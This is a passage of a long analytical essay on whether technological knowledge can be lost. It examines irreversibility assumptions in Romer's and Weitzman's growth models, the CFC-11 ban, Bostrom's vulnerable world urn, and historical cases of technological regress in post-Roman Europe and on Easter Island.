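# Can Technological Knowledge Be Unlearned? Irreversibility in Models of Growth and Risk

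## What it means to say that knowledge cannot be unlearned

Economists who model growth usually assume that a society keeps every technique it discovers, and those who model dangerous technology have borrowed the assumption. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a theoretical paper on regulating a technology whose harms are not yet known, Koh and Sanguanmoo write that "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to." They do not argue for the claim, but in a footnote they cite Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998), a model of growth in which new ideas come from combining old ones.

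Whether knowledge can be unlearned matters to regulators. Suppose a regulator lets a laboratory develop a technology, learns five years later that it is dangerous, and halts further development. If knowledge is irreversible, meaning that the total can grow or stand still but never shrink, the halt prevents new discoveries but leaves the danger from those already made. The regulator could have avoided that danger only by acting before the discoveries were made. If know-how instead fades when nobody uses it, a halt also gradually reduces the existing danger, so the regulator can be somewhat less cautious at the start.

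Modellers express the danger as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Even a small hazard adds up if it never falls. At an illustrative constant rate of one in a thousand per year, the chance of a catastrophe is about 9.5 percent within a century and about 63 percent within a thousand years. The long-run risk after a halt therefore depends heavily on whether the remaining hazard stays constant or declines as people forget.

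### Ideas, skills and the knowledge stock

The case for irreversibility starts from a difference between ideas and machines. A lathe wears out, and only one workshop can use it at a time, but the instructions for building a lathe do not wear out, and any number of workshops can use them at once. Economists call a good nonrival when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) gives the example of a computer chip design, which engineers invent once and the firm can then use in one factory or ten. It also quotes an 1813 letter in which Thomas Jefferson compared receiving an idea to lighting one's taper from another man's without dimming his flame.

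Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a growth model on this property. He grants that a design is always stored on some physical object, such as paper or a disk, and claims only that copying it costs very little compared with creating it. Training a second person to add, by contrast, costs as much as training the first. A person's skills are lost when they die, but any formula or blueprint they produced remains.

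The knowledge stock, the total of usable ideas or techniques a society has, goes by the letter *A* in growth models. Romer measures it as a count of designs, and in his model it grows according to

$$\dot{A} = \delta H_A A$$

where $\dot{A}$ is the number of new designs per unit of time, $H_A$ is the human capital (roughly, trained people) at work in research, and $\delta$ is a productivity constant. Nothing on the right-hand side can be negative. Send every researcher home, so that $H_A = 0$, and *A* stops growing but does not fall. To let the stock shrink, a modeller would have to subtract a term such as $fA$, where $f$ is a forgetting rate: the share of know-how lost per unit of time when nobody uses it. With $f$ at 5 percent a year and no research at all, half the stock would be gone in about 14 years. Romer's equation has no such term.

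Nonrivalry does not by itself make knowledge irreversible. It means that use does not deplete an idea, but neglect still might. Neglect is less of a threat when an idea is easy to copy: if a thousand libraries hold a design, all thousand have to lose it before society does. This argument is good for designs but weaker for the people who can make a design work. Skilled people do die in Romer's model, but he holds the total stock of human capital fixed, so in effect education replaces every lost skill with an equal one. And because he measures human capital in years of education and training, an engineer who can run one particular process counts the same as any other engineer with the same schooling. The model therefore cannot represent the loss of a craft that only a few dozen people ever had.

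Knowledge can be explicit or tacit. People can write down explicit knowledge, store it and copy it without its author. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people hold themselves and pass on by working together. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, brought this distinction into the argument about whether a society can lose a technology. Their everyday example of tacit knowledge, from the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, is riding a bicycle. Most people can do it, few could explain how, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a long list of instructions. They think that much laboratory work is similar, and that someone with only book knowledge who tries a delicate experiment from written instructions will fail at first and learn slowly, if at all.

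The boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge is blurry. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge, which covers both what nobody has put into words and what perhaps nobody could. In Carrigan's own example, Iranian engineers' centrifuges kept destroying themselves until the engineers discovered that technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the machines. That lesson becomes explicit once somebody writes down "wear fabric gloves", but written instructions are not enough to teach someone to balance on a bicycle. A good manual can therefore preserve knowledge that is merely unwritten, while knowledge that resists writing has to be passed from teacher to pupil without a break.

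### Four things "reversal" can mean

People who say that a technology can or cannot be reversed may mean any of four things:

- *Oblivion*: nobody knows how to do it any longer, and no usable instructions remain.
- *Lapse*: the record survives, but nobody can carry it out without relearning.
- *Disuse*: people could do it tomorrow, and do not.
- *Repair*: the harm already done heals, whatever people know.

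Technological regress is a society's loss of techniques it once used. It includes oblivion and lapse but not disuse or repair, which involve no loss of technique.

The industrial gas CFC-11 shows how much these can differ. It is one of the chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers once used in spray cans, foams, air conditioners and refrigerators. High in the atmosphere, chlorine from these compounds destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Countries agreed to replace such substances in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and a worldwide ban on producing CFC-11 followed in 2010. According to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025), the treaty has eliminated more than 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls.

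The knowledge of how to make CFC-11 was not lost. Nobody tried to destroy the chemistry, which is still in patents and handbooks. The skill did not lapse either, since somebody apparently started making the gas again. Global emissions of CFC-11 rose between 2012 and 2017, and NOAA (2021), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, thinks new and unreported production may be the reason. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11* (Park, Prinn, Rigby et al., 2021) found signs of such production in eastern China. The motive is uncertain, but Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* mentions the possibility that some foam makers were unwilling to move to a second generation of substitutes after the first came under restriction in 2013.

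Whoever made the gas apparently did not need to reinvent anything. But the gap was only three or four years, and chemical firms were producing related gases throughout, so the episode is weak evidence about what would happen after forty years without practice.

The ban led people to stop using CFC-11, but disuse lasts only as long as something keeps them from going back. Between 2018 and 2019 emissions fell by about as much as they had risen, which Park and colleagues tentatively credit to timely reporting and to action by Chinese industry and government. They also estimate that by 2019 eastern China held up to 112,000 tonnes more unreleased CFC-11 than before 2013.

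Repairing the ozone layer takes even longer. IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025), reporting findings by NASA and NOAA, explains that chlorine and bromine from the banned compounds can linger in the atmosphere for decades to centuries, and that old building insulation and landfills still contain some of the chemicals. Levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by only about a third relative to levels before the ozone hole. A 2022 international assessment projected that the ozone layer over Antarctica would return to its 1980 state by 2066. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers expect the hole to recover by the 2070s, and attributes this year's large hole to an unusually strong polar vortex. The ozone layer can recover completely while chemists still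 know how to make CFC-11, and if they all forgot, the gas already in the air would not clear any sooner.

The distinction also matters for Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, in which the level of research and development can only rise. They allow that level to stand for other things too, including how widely people have deployed a technology. The remark about bombs supports irreversibility for know-how but not for deployment. Chlorofluorocarbons are a counterexample to irreversible deployment, since they were once used in household products and have been nearly eliminated. Deployment may be hard to undo for other reasons (Koh and Sanguanmoo describe some new financial products as "sticky"), but the claim that it is hard to get people to stop using a technology needs its own evidence.

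### Forgetting and obsolescence

Economists publish depreciation rates for knowledge that, taken at face value, would suggest it is forgotten quickly. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Private domestic investment* (2025), reports about $1.325 trillion in depreciation of private intellectual property products for 2024. Dror Poleg, who runs a data site built on the bureau's figures, calculates that this is 24.4 percent of the recorded stock, nearly twice the 13.7 percent for equipment.

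But these figures measure market value. Pakes and Schankerman (1979) made this point in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Knowledge, Research Gestation Lags*, which gave one of the first explicit estimates. They used records from the 1930s in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, where patent owners had to pay a yearly fee to keep a patent in force. An owner who pays must expect at least that much revenue from the patent in the coming year. They could therefore estimate how fast the revenue was falling from the share of patents that owners gave up at each age and the rate at which the fees rose. They estimated a decline of 25 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 18 to 36 percent. Earlier researchers had commonly assumed 4 to 7 percent, by analogy with the wear on physical capital.

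Pakes and Schankerman thought the analogy was wrong. Revenue falls, they wrote, "not from any decay in the productivity of knowledge" but because newer inventions displace the old one and because the inventor cannot keep the benefits from other people. The second cause is close to the opposite of forgetting, because the inventor earns less when more people have the knowledge. This is clearest with patents, where the inventor discloses the invention in return for protection. *Deflating Intangible Investment* (2021) describes what is disclosed as common knowledge that stays permanently available. When the protection runs out, the asset loses value in its owner's accounts, but society still has the idea.

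Later estimates are, if anything, higher. In *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, Li and Hall (2016) studied ten research-intensive American industries from 1987 to 2007 and found rates mostly above the traditional 15 percent, including 73.3 percent a year for the car industry. These rates measure how quickly research stops adding to the profits of the firm that paid for it, not how quickly the firm forgets what it knows. Li and Hall deliberately exclude any longer-lasting benefit to others.

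The same caution applies to models in which *A* itself can fall. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), a large knowledge stock can make new ideas so hard to find that they no longer make up for obsolescence. The stock then shrinks until discovery becomes easier again, and under some conditions the economy alternates between periods of high and low innovation. This can happen without anyone forgetting anything. Romer's model has no obsolescence because new goods never displace old ones, which he admits is unrealistic. Adding obsolescence would make little difference to the claim about bombs, because an obsolete bomb can still explode.

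Obsolescence can eventually lead to forgetting, since few people train apprentices in a technique that no longer sells. Estimating how long this takes requires data other than depreciation rates.

### The positions

There are two views on whether technological knowledge can be lost. One is that it only accumulates. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Bostrom writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." He adds that even if people forgot how to make his imagined easy-to-make nuclear weapon, they would rediscover it once research in nuclear physics resumed. The other view is that know-how is lost when people stop practising it. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that textbook physics will not vanish short of a social catastrophe, but they expect tacit knowledge to be lost when the people who hold it die. The two views are partly compatible, because Bostrom denies that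 the loss would last, while MacKenzie and Spinardi predict a lapse. They still disagree about how long relearning would take and how much safety the delay would provide.

There are three views on policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo would cap development early, before anyone has learnt what lies beyond the cap, and adjust it as the regulator learns more. The second view is that a halt leaves existing danger in place. Bostrom argues that a world that has discovered a sufficiently destructive technology stays vulnerable until it either regresses or finds a protective technology, which is a reason to continue development if protection is within reach. The third view is that governments should accept that the knowledge exists and control its use, as they did with CFC-11.

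## The view that knowledge only accumulates

Koh and Sanguanmoo support their remark about bombs by citing Weitzman's growth model. Weitzman assumes irreversibility in that model, so the model is not evidence for it. The better reasons to believe that knowledge lasts come from Romer and from ordinary facts about copying, and they are stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others.

### Growth from combined ideas

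Weitzman compares invention to the work of an agricultural research station, where breeders cross existing plants to get new varieties. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* retells another of his examples, Thomas Edison's search for a light bulb filament. Edison combined thousands of materials with the rest of his apparatus until one worked. Other inventors could then use the bulb as an ingredient in desk lamps, spotlights and headlights.

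The model reduces this to counting. Let $A(t)$ be the number of useful ideas a society has at time $t$. The number of different pairs it can make from $A$ ideas is

$$C(A) = \frac{A(A-1)}{2}$$

Some of those pairs were already available one period earlier, so the number of new ones is

$$H(t) = C[A(t)] - C[A(t-1)]$$

If a share $\pi$ of the new pairs turn out to be useful, the stock grows by

$$A(t+1) - A(t) = \pi H(t)$$

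*On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models* (Privileggi, 2010) reproduces these equations for combinations of any fixed number of ideas, but pairs are enough to show how the model behaves.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through a society that starts with 100 ideas and finds that 1 percent of pairs are useful. The 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 successes and bring the stock to 149. Those 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, but the society has already tried 4,950 of them. The remaining 6,076 yield about 60 more successes, for a stock of about 210. Continuing the calculation, and rounding down each time, gives the following:

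| Period | Ideas | New pairs | Successes | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 49% |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | 40% |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | 51% |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | 89% |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | 214% |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 | 840% |

Growth looks fairly steady for three periods and then accelerates sharply, because the number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of ideas. In period 6 the society would have 17,591 ideas and about 153 million new pairs to test.

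Real economies do not grow like this, which Weitzman attributes to the cost of testing ideas. The essay assumes that each test costs $1 million. At that price, the entire US output of 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. The tests in period 5 would take between 7 and 8 percent of that output, which is a lot but possible. The tests in period 6 would cost more than seven times that output.

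To include this limit, the model makes the success rate depend on $J$, the resources that go into research, relative to the number of pairs:

$$A(t+1) - A(t) = H\,\pi(J/H)$$

The function $\pi$ is zero when there are no resources, rises as resources per pair increase, and never exceeds one. While pairs are scarce, the supply of pairs limits growth. Once there are far more pairs than the society can fund tests for, $J/H$ is close to zero and $\pi(J/H)$ is approximately $\pi'(0) \times J/H$, where $\pi'(0)$ is the slope of the function at zero. The two $H$s then cancel, and the number of new ideas per period is approximately $\pi'(0)J$. From then on, only more research spending raises this number. If the society spends a constant share of its output on research, growth settles at a constant rate.

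Nothing in these equations subtracts from *A*. The success rate cannot be negative, and the number of new pairs can be negative only if the stock has already fallen. A stock that starts out steady or growing therefore never shrinks.

The equations stop making sense if knowledge shrinks. If the society with 149 ideas loses nine of them, it can make 9,730 pairs, down from 11,026 a period earlier, so the formula gives it minus 1,296 new pairs. At a success rate of 1 percent, it would then lose another 13 ideas for no reason. With research resources included, the formula gives no answer, since $\pi$ is not defined for negative numbers. A modeller who wanted to add forgetting would also have to keep track of which ideas the society had lost and which pairs it had already tried.

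Weitzman thus assumes irreversibility. His main theme, according to his abstract, is instead the limits to growth, which he thinks lie more in our ability to process potential ideas than in our ability to generate them. The citation shows that Koh and Sanguanmoo are following normal practice in growth theory, but it gives no independent reason to think that people will always know how to build bombs.

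The premise also limits which futures the model can produce. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, growth can stop if ideas become harder and harder to combine, become infinite if they become easier to combine, and stay steady in between. In the worst case, a society stops advancing, but it never ends up knowing less than it did before.

### What a halt does to the stock

A halt in this model means setting *J* to zero. Since $\pi(0) = 0$, no tests succeed, and $A(t+1) = A(t)$. The society neither gains nor loses knowledge, however long the halt lasts.

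Oddly, however, a one-period pause in research becomes permanent in this model. If the society with 149 ideas closes its laboratories for one period, its 6,076 new pairs go untested and the stock stays at 149. When the laboratories reopen, the number of new pairs is $C(149) - C(149)$, which is zero, so the society has nothing to test, no matter how much money it has. This happens because the formula counts a pair as new for one period only, whether or not anybody tests it.

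This result is an artefact of how the model counts, not a prediction that a short pause would end science. A modeller could fix it by carrying the untested pairs forward. But because of it, the model gives no credible account of how easily discovery would resume after a halt, even though the stock of ideas survives one in the model.

The problem disappears in a continuous-time version by Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*. There the stock grows according to

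$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{sY}{\Phi(A)}$$

where $Y$ is total output, $s$ is the share of it that goes to research, and $\Phi(A)$ is the expected cost of one more useful idea. Again there is no loss term. If *s* is zero, knowledge stands still, and as soon as *s* rises again, growth resumes at the same cost per idea as before.

Tsur and Zemel use this assumption. In one of their cases, a society has little capital relative to its knowledge, so its best plan is to build up capital before it begins research. Waiting does not make research more expensive. In another case, a society spends heavily on research for a while and then stops permanently. Its capital declines for years afterwards, but its knowledge stays at the level it had reached when research stopped.

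It would be a mistake to treat this easy restart as a finding about research. In continuous time, the number of new pairs depends on how fast knowledge is growing:

$$H = C'(A)\frac{dA}{dt}$$

The growth of knowledge therefore appears on both sides of the equation, and we get the formula above only by dividing both sides by it. That step is valid only if growth is not zero. Zero growth also satisfies the original equation, however much the society spends, which is the same dead end as in the discrete version. Tsur and Zemel's formula sensibly leaves out this absurd solution, but that choice is why growth can restart without penalty in the model. We would need evidence from industries that stopped and started again to learn how long a field takes to revive after a real halt.

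### The same assumption in other growth models

Romer's equation, too, has no loss term. Jones and others have since built models in which ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, which might seem to let in some kind of decline. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about whether automation could greatly speed up growth, uses an equation of this type:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\phi} I_A^{\lambda}$$

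The left-hand side is the growth rate of knowledge. On the right, $I_A$ is investment in ideas, $\lambda$ governs how strongly growth responds to that investment, and a positive $\phi$ makes ideas harder to find as the stock of knowledge gets larger. If $\phi$ is 1, doubling the stock of knowledge halves its growth rate for the same investment. The growth rate can approach zero but is never negative. Without any investment it is exactly zero, as in Romer's model.

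*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* also describes a 2021 model by Jones that makes knowledge permanent in another way. In this model, ideas differ in productivity, and only the best one found so far counts for each activity. Light bulbs, for example, are valuable mainly because they are better than candles, rather than because they add a second source of light. Improvements get rapidly harder to find. In the essay's example, where productivity follows a bell curve, inventors need about six attempts to beat a technique with a productivity of 1 and more than 3 million to beat one with a productivity of 5. But the best result so far, like a sporting record, can only stay the same or improve.

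This model at least allows a technique to go out of use. It also shows why growth economists need not care much whether anyone remembers the technique afterwards. If everyone forgot how to make candles, productivity in lighting would stay the same as long as somebody could still make bulbs. But a weapons regulator does need to care, because a bomb built with an obsolete technique can still explode.

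Romer's model has no obsolescence, so no technique in it goes out of use. We therefore cannot use the model to learn what happens to know-how that nobody practises.

The missing loss term may not reflect much conviction that knowledge is never lost, because growth economists also leave out other kinds of loss for convenience. Romer assumes that machines never wear out, and remarks that including wear would only add a familiar term to the cost of capital. Privileggi also assumes that capital does not depreciate. Neither can believe this is literally true. For knowledge, though, Romer does have a reason, which is that designs outlast the people who produce them.

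A few recent models do let the stock of knowledge shrink. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, knowledge becomes obsolete. In *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (2026), newer work supersedes older work. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), the stock shrinks when the burden of checking ideas outweighs the production of new ones. None of these mechanisms involves people forgetting how to do something for lack of practice.

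### Reasons to believe it

Cheap copying is the main reason to think the assumption is roughly right, because it does not take many copies to make complete loss very unlikely. As an illustration, suppose that each copy of a text has a 90 percent chance of perishing within a century, which is not a very generous assumption, and that copies perish independently. With ten handwritten copies, the chance that all of them disappear is about 35 percent. With a hundred it is about one in 38,000, and with a thousand, a small print run, it is negligible.

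The assumption that copies are lost independently is the weak part of this calculation. One war can burn many libraries, and a change of computer format can make every copy of a file unreadable at once. People also tend to lose interest in a subject at the same time, so nobody replaces the copies that wear out. Loss is therefore more likely than the calculation suggests, though it probably remains unlikely for anything in wide circulation. A more serious limitation is that the calculation gives only the chance that a manual survives, which is higher than the chance that a reader could follow it.

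Skills can also survive because many people have them. If a hundred thousand technicians in twenty countries can do something, no single death, bankruptcy or change of government will end it, and any one of those countries could teach the rest. This is a good reason to expect welding to survive, but a weaker one for weapons, since governments restrict the most dangerous techniques to a small number of people with security clearances. Bostrom counts only nine states with nuclear weapons. Secrecy is meant to stop knowledge from spreading, but it also reduces the number of people who would have to forget it for it to be lost.

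Weitzman's account of invention suggests a further reason, though he used it to explain growth. If new techniques contain old ones, people who practise the new techniques preserve the old ones. A firm that makes headlights, for example, has to know how to make bulbs. A society can more easily lose a technique that nothing else depends on, or one whose successors all now use different components.

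Finally, growth economists are mostly trying to explain modern economies, where any losses of knowledge are small beside the gains. Romer starts from the fact that an hour's work in the United States produced ten times as much value in his day as a century earlier. If such an economy loses a little knowledge each year, economists observe only the net gain. Growth is the same whether an economy adds 2 percent to its knowledge each year and loses nothing, or adds 3 percent and loses 1 percent, so the difference hardly matters for explaining growth.

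The assumption that knowledge only accumulates matters a great deal once research stops. An economy that forgets nothing keeps all its knowledge indefinitely, while one that goes on forgetting 1 percent a year loses half in about 69 years. We cannot use growth figures from countries that have never stopped doing research to determine which outcome to expect. The assumption therefore does little harm where growth economists use it, but Koh and Sanguanmoo apply it to a problem where a lot depends on it.

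### Bostrom's urn

In growth models, *A* counts useful ideas, so their permanence is beneficial. Bostrom also treats ideas as permanent but allows some to be harmful. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People are good at drawing balls out but have no way to put them back. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes more to luck than to careful policy.

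The vulnerable world hypothesis is Bostrom's name for the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. In his more precise version, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at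 all confident that it is false.

His main illustration is an imaginary history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard, who really did think of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough for a bomb. He wants to keep this secret, but he cannot persuade many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, the physicists who lose their jobs will wonder why, and some will guess correctly. Scientists in other countries will discover it independently. Confiscating the materials is hopeless because glass is everywhere. Eventually so many cities are in ruins that nobody can build a bomb any more, but the survivors pass on the method until their descendants can make sheet glass and electricity again. If they forget it, later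 physicists rediscover it.

The last step of this argument does not depend on memory. It would work even if everybody forgot completely, as long as nature stayed the same and people took up physics again. In terms of the urn, forgetting puts the ball back, and then somebody draws it again. So Bostrom's denial that we can un-invent things includes both the claim that an idea like this is very hard to forget and the claim that forgetting it would not help for long. An example of a society losing a technique would count against the first claim but not the second.

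The urn adds a risk to each new discovery, so in Weitzman's model the risk per period grows with the number of discoveries. If one successful idea in 100,000 is a black ball, the chance of drawing at least one in the worked example rises from about 0.05 percent in period 0, which has 49 successes, to between 14 and 15 percent in period 5, which has 15,720. A society that makes discoveries faster should therefore expect to draw a black ball sooner. A halt would prevent further draws but would not remove the danger from balls already drawn, which other modellers describe with a hazard rate.

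Bostrom also suggests picturing a crowd of prospectors who all reach into the urn at once, hoping for money and fame. Tsur and Zemel instead model a single regulator who decides how much the whole society spends on research and can therefore set it to zero. In Bostrom's picture, no one regulator can order a halt, and if one laboratory or country forgets a technique, the others may still have it.

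How much the permanence of knowledge matters depends on why a technology is dangerous. Three of the four kinds of danger Bostrom describes illustrate this. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, a few malicious people could cause a disaster, and the danger would last as long as anybody knew how to make them. In "safe first strike", the danger comes from powerful states with strong incentives to attack, for example because a new way to track submarines lets one side destroy the other's whole arsenal. Those states would keep their weapons programmes running, so forgetting is hardly relevant. In "worse global warming", enormous numbers of people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful. Societies would have to forget some of their most ordinary industrial techniques to remove that danger.

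The remaining possibility is a technology with a hidden flaw that causes a catastrophe by accident, even if people are well coordinated. If its first use is fatal, it makes no difference whether the knowledge would have lasted. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter, though he thinks the chance of this is negligible. But scientists do get such calculations wrong. Before the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, they predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

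The case for permanence is therefore most important for technologies like easy nuclear weapons, an example that strongly favours Bostrom's view. All the knowledge involved is explicit, since the recipe fits in a sentence and anyone who hears it can follow it without training. Bostrom classes real nuclear weapons as a grey ball because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He also accepts that a black-ball technology might at first need special equipment and expert users, and that several years might pass before an average person could use it. During those years, a society could lose the ability to carry out the idea while still knowing it. The urn metaphor cannot represent this loss, because a ball is either in the urn or out of it.

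Bostrom also suggests repairs for other faults in the metaphor. If the colour of a ball cannot be predicted at all, there is no point in trying to choose safer ones, so he proposes that the balls also differ in texture and that texture gives some clue to colour. A commenter in the online discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* makes a related objection that the urn makes our situation look more deterministic than it is. Bostrom also imagines elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags out others. This strengthens his view about forgetting, because if people still use techniques closely related to a lost one, those techniques will tend to lead them back to it, and keeping it lost would mean giving up the related techniques too.

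The vulnerable world hypothesis does not require knowledge to be irreversible, since Bostrom allows that technological regress could end a period of vulnerability. He thinks the world would probably be better off if uranium enrichment somehow became harder and more expensive, and writes that we should ideally want "not technological progress but technological regress" there. He doubts, however, that anyone could bring this about on purpose.

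## The view that unpractised know-how is lost

Romer's and Weitzman's equations cannot describe a society that knows less than its ancestors did. Aiyar, Dalgaard and Moav (2007), in *Technological Progress and Regress in Pre-industrial Times*, think this is a serious omission. They write that standard growth models treat knowledge as a stock "which may stagnate but never shrinks", yet people lost important techniques during long periods of history. They accept that the assumption suits modern economies. But before printing and widespread literacy, people kept most technical knowledge in their heads, and it survived only if each generation taught it to the next.

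### How a smaller market destroys knowledge

In their model, people get their income from land and a range of specialised goods. Each specialised good requires its own technique, which has a fixed cost. A brickmaker, for example, has to build a kiln whether he sells a hundred bricks or a hundred thousand. He stays in business only if his sales cover that cost, and his sales depend on how many people there are to buy.

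For the whole economy, the number of techniques that a population of size $L$ can support is

$$A^* = cL^k$$

where $c$ depends on the land and on the fixed costs, and $k$ is between 0 and 1/3. People can only use techniques they know, so the number in use is either the knowledge stock $A$ or the supportable number $A^*$, whichever is smaller. The crucial assumption is that people teach only the techniques they use. If each generation also adds a share $\gamma$ of new discoveries, the stock changes roughly as follows:

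$$A_{t+1} = (1+\gamma)\min(A_t, A^*_t)$$

Nobody forgets a technique in regular use, but one that goes unused for a whole generation disappears completely. This differs from subtracting a constant forgetting rate.

Population in turn depends on knowledge. The size of the next generation is proportional to total income, so people who become better off have more children, until income per person falls back to subsistence.

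As an illustration, suppose that $k$ is 1/4 and that a society of 100,000 people uses 100 techniques, exactly as many as it can support. An epidemic then kills half the population. The survivors can support only 84 techniques, because half to the power of 1/4 is about 0.84. Working the model forward, and leaving out new discoveries, gives two different recoveries, depending on whether people remember the 16 techniques they have stopped using:

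| Generations after the epidemic | Population if they remember | Techniques in use | Population if they forget | Techniques in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 84 | 50,000 | 84 |
| 1 | 71,000 | 92 | 71,000 | 84 |
| 2 | 84,000 | 96 | 82,000 | 84 |
| 3 | 92,000 | 98 | 87,000 | 84 |
| 4 | 96,000 | 99 | 89,000 | 84 |
| 5 | 98,000 | 99 | 90,000 | 84 |

A society that remembers the techniques it has stopped practising is almost back to normal after five generations. If it forgets them, the population levels off at about 91,000, which is enough people to support about 98 techniques, but they know only 84.

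From then on, recovery depends on how quickly people discover or rediscover techniques. If they add 1 percent per generation, they need about 18 generations to get back to 100, or 450 years at 25 years per generation. If they add 10 percent, they need about two generations. Aiyar and colleagues therefore expect regress to last only where discovery is slow.

The model predicts the direction of the loss more reliably than its size. With $k$ below 1/3, a society whose population halves never loses more than about 21 percent of its techniques. But $k$ is this low because the model assumes that fixed costs rise as the economy becomes more complex, mainly to keep the mathematics clear. If fixed costs were constant, halving the population would halve the number of techniques. The model also treats all techniques as interchangeable, so it cannot predict which ones a shrinking society will lose.

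### Roman builders and Easter Islanders

The main historical case is Europe after the fall of the western Roman Empire. On the estimates Aiyar and colleagues use, the population fell to nearly half its Roman level and recovered only early in the second millennium. By their account, builders lost the recipe for pozzolana cement, a mortar that hardens under water, and did not relearn or reinvent it until the early 13th century. North of the Alps, builders did not use fired brick from about the fifth century until the first half of the twelfth.

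Of the examples, brickmaking best fits the proposed mechanism. Roman builders had bricks made in advance and delivered to the site, which was worthwhile only with enough large commissions. This let them finish the enormous Baths of Caracalla in five years, whereas medieval builders took 87 years over Notre-Dame. When the commissions stopped, brickmaking was no longer profitable, and eventually nobody was left to teach it.

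But archaeologists cannot easily tell whether people stopped building in brick because they no longer knew how or because nobody would pay for it. The absence of new brick buildings is direct evidence only of disuse, from which we have to infer that the knowledge lapsed. After seven centuries, that inference is reasonable for northern Europe, though brickmakers may have continued elsewhere.

There is more direct evidence of forgetting from Rome, where most 15th-century residents reportedly did not know what the ancient aqueducts were for. Some believed that one of them had carried olive oil from Naples. Architects had also long forgotten how the Romans built the Pantheon when Florence announced a competition in 1418 to design its cathedral dome, which would be slightly wider than the Pantheon's. Filippo Brunelleschi worked out a method after long inspections of the Pantheon and other Roman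 buildings. Unlike the inventor of a completely new technique, he knew that such a dome was possible and had a finished one to study.

Some of the losses were also only regional. Western Europeans lost much of Greek medicine, for example, but scholars in the Islamic world preserved it, and western Europeans later relearned it from the works of Avicenna and Averroes.

Aiyar and colleagues also offer statistics, which are less convincing. The number of major inventions per decade fell and rose again along with Europe's population. But inventions are additions to knowledge, and we would also see few of them if the stock of knowledge had stopped growing without shrinking. Lead trapped in Greenland's ice indicates a long decline in economic activity, but that could have happened without anyone forgetting anything.

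Easter Island is a clearer case in one respect, because its people lived over a thousand miles from the nearest habitable island and had no neighbours to relearn from. They raised huge stone statues between about 1000 and 1600. When James Cook arrived in 1774, they had long since stopped, and the dominant legend was that the statues had walked to their platforms. Their ancestors must have been excellent boatbuilders to reach the island, yet in 1722 the Dutch explorer Jacob Roggeveen found the islanders' canoes leaky and thought the islanders did not know how to seal the seams.

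The proposed cause is again a fall in population, but the evidence for an early fall is weak. It depends on comparing archaeologists' estimates of a peak between 7,000 and 20,000 people with Roggeveen's estimate of 3,000. The best-documented decline came later, after slave raids and probably smallpox, and left 111 islanders in 1872. The loss of the island's forest could also explain the poor canoes, since even a skilled boatbuilder would have lacked good timber. The lack of timber could in turn have caused the islanders to forget boatbuilding, since people who cannot build boats cannot teach the skill, but we cannot tell from the poor canoes alone whether this happened.

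The island's script is better evidence. Wooden tablets with inscriptions survived, but by the 20th century the islanders could no longer read them. Scholars disagree about whether the script is older than the Spanish visit of 1770, but in either case the ability to read it was lost. Written records therefore preserve knowledge only as long as people keep learning to read them.

### How people can lose a skill they still use

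People have lost techniques because they stopped using them. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, describes how a small population might also lose a skill it still practises, because each generation copies it imperfectly.

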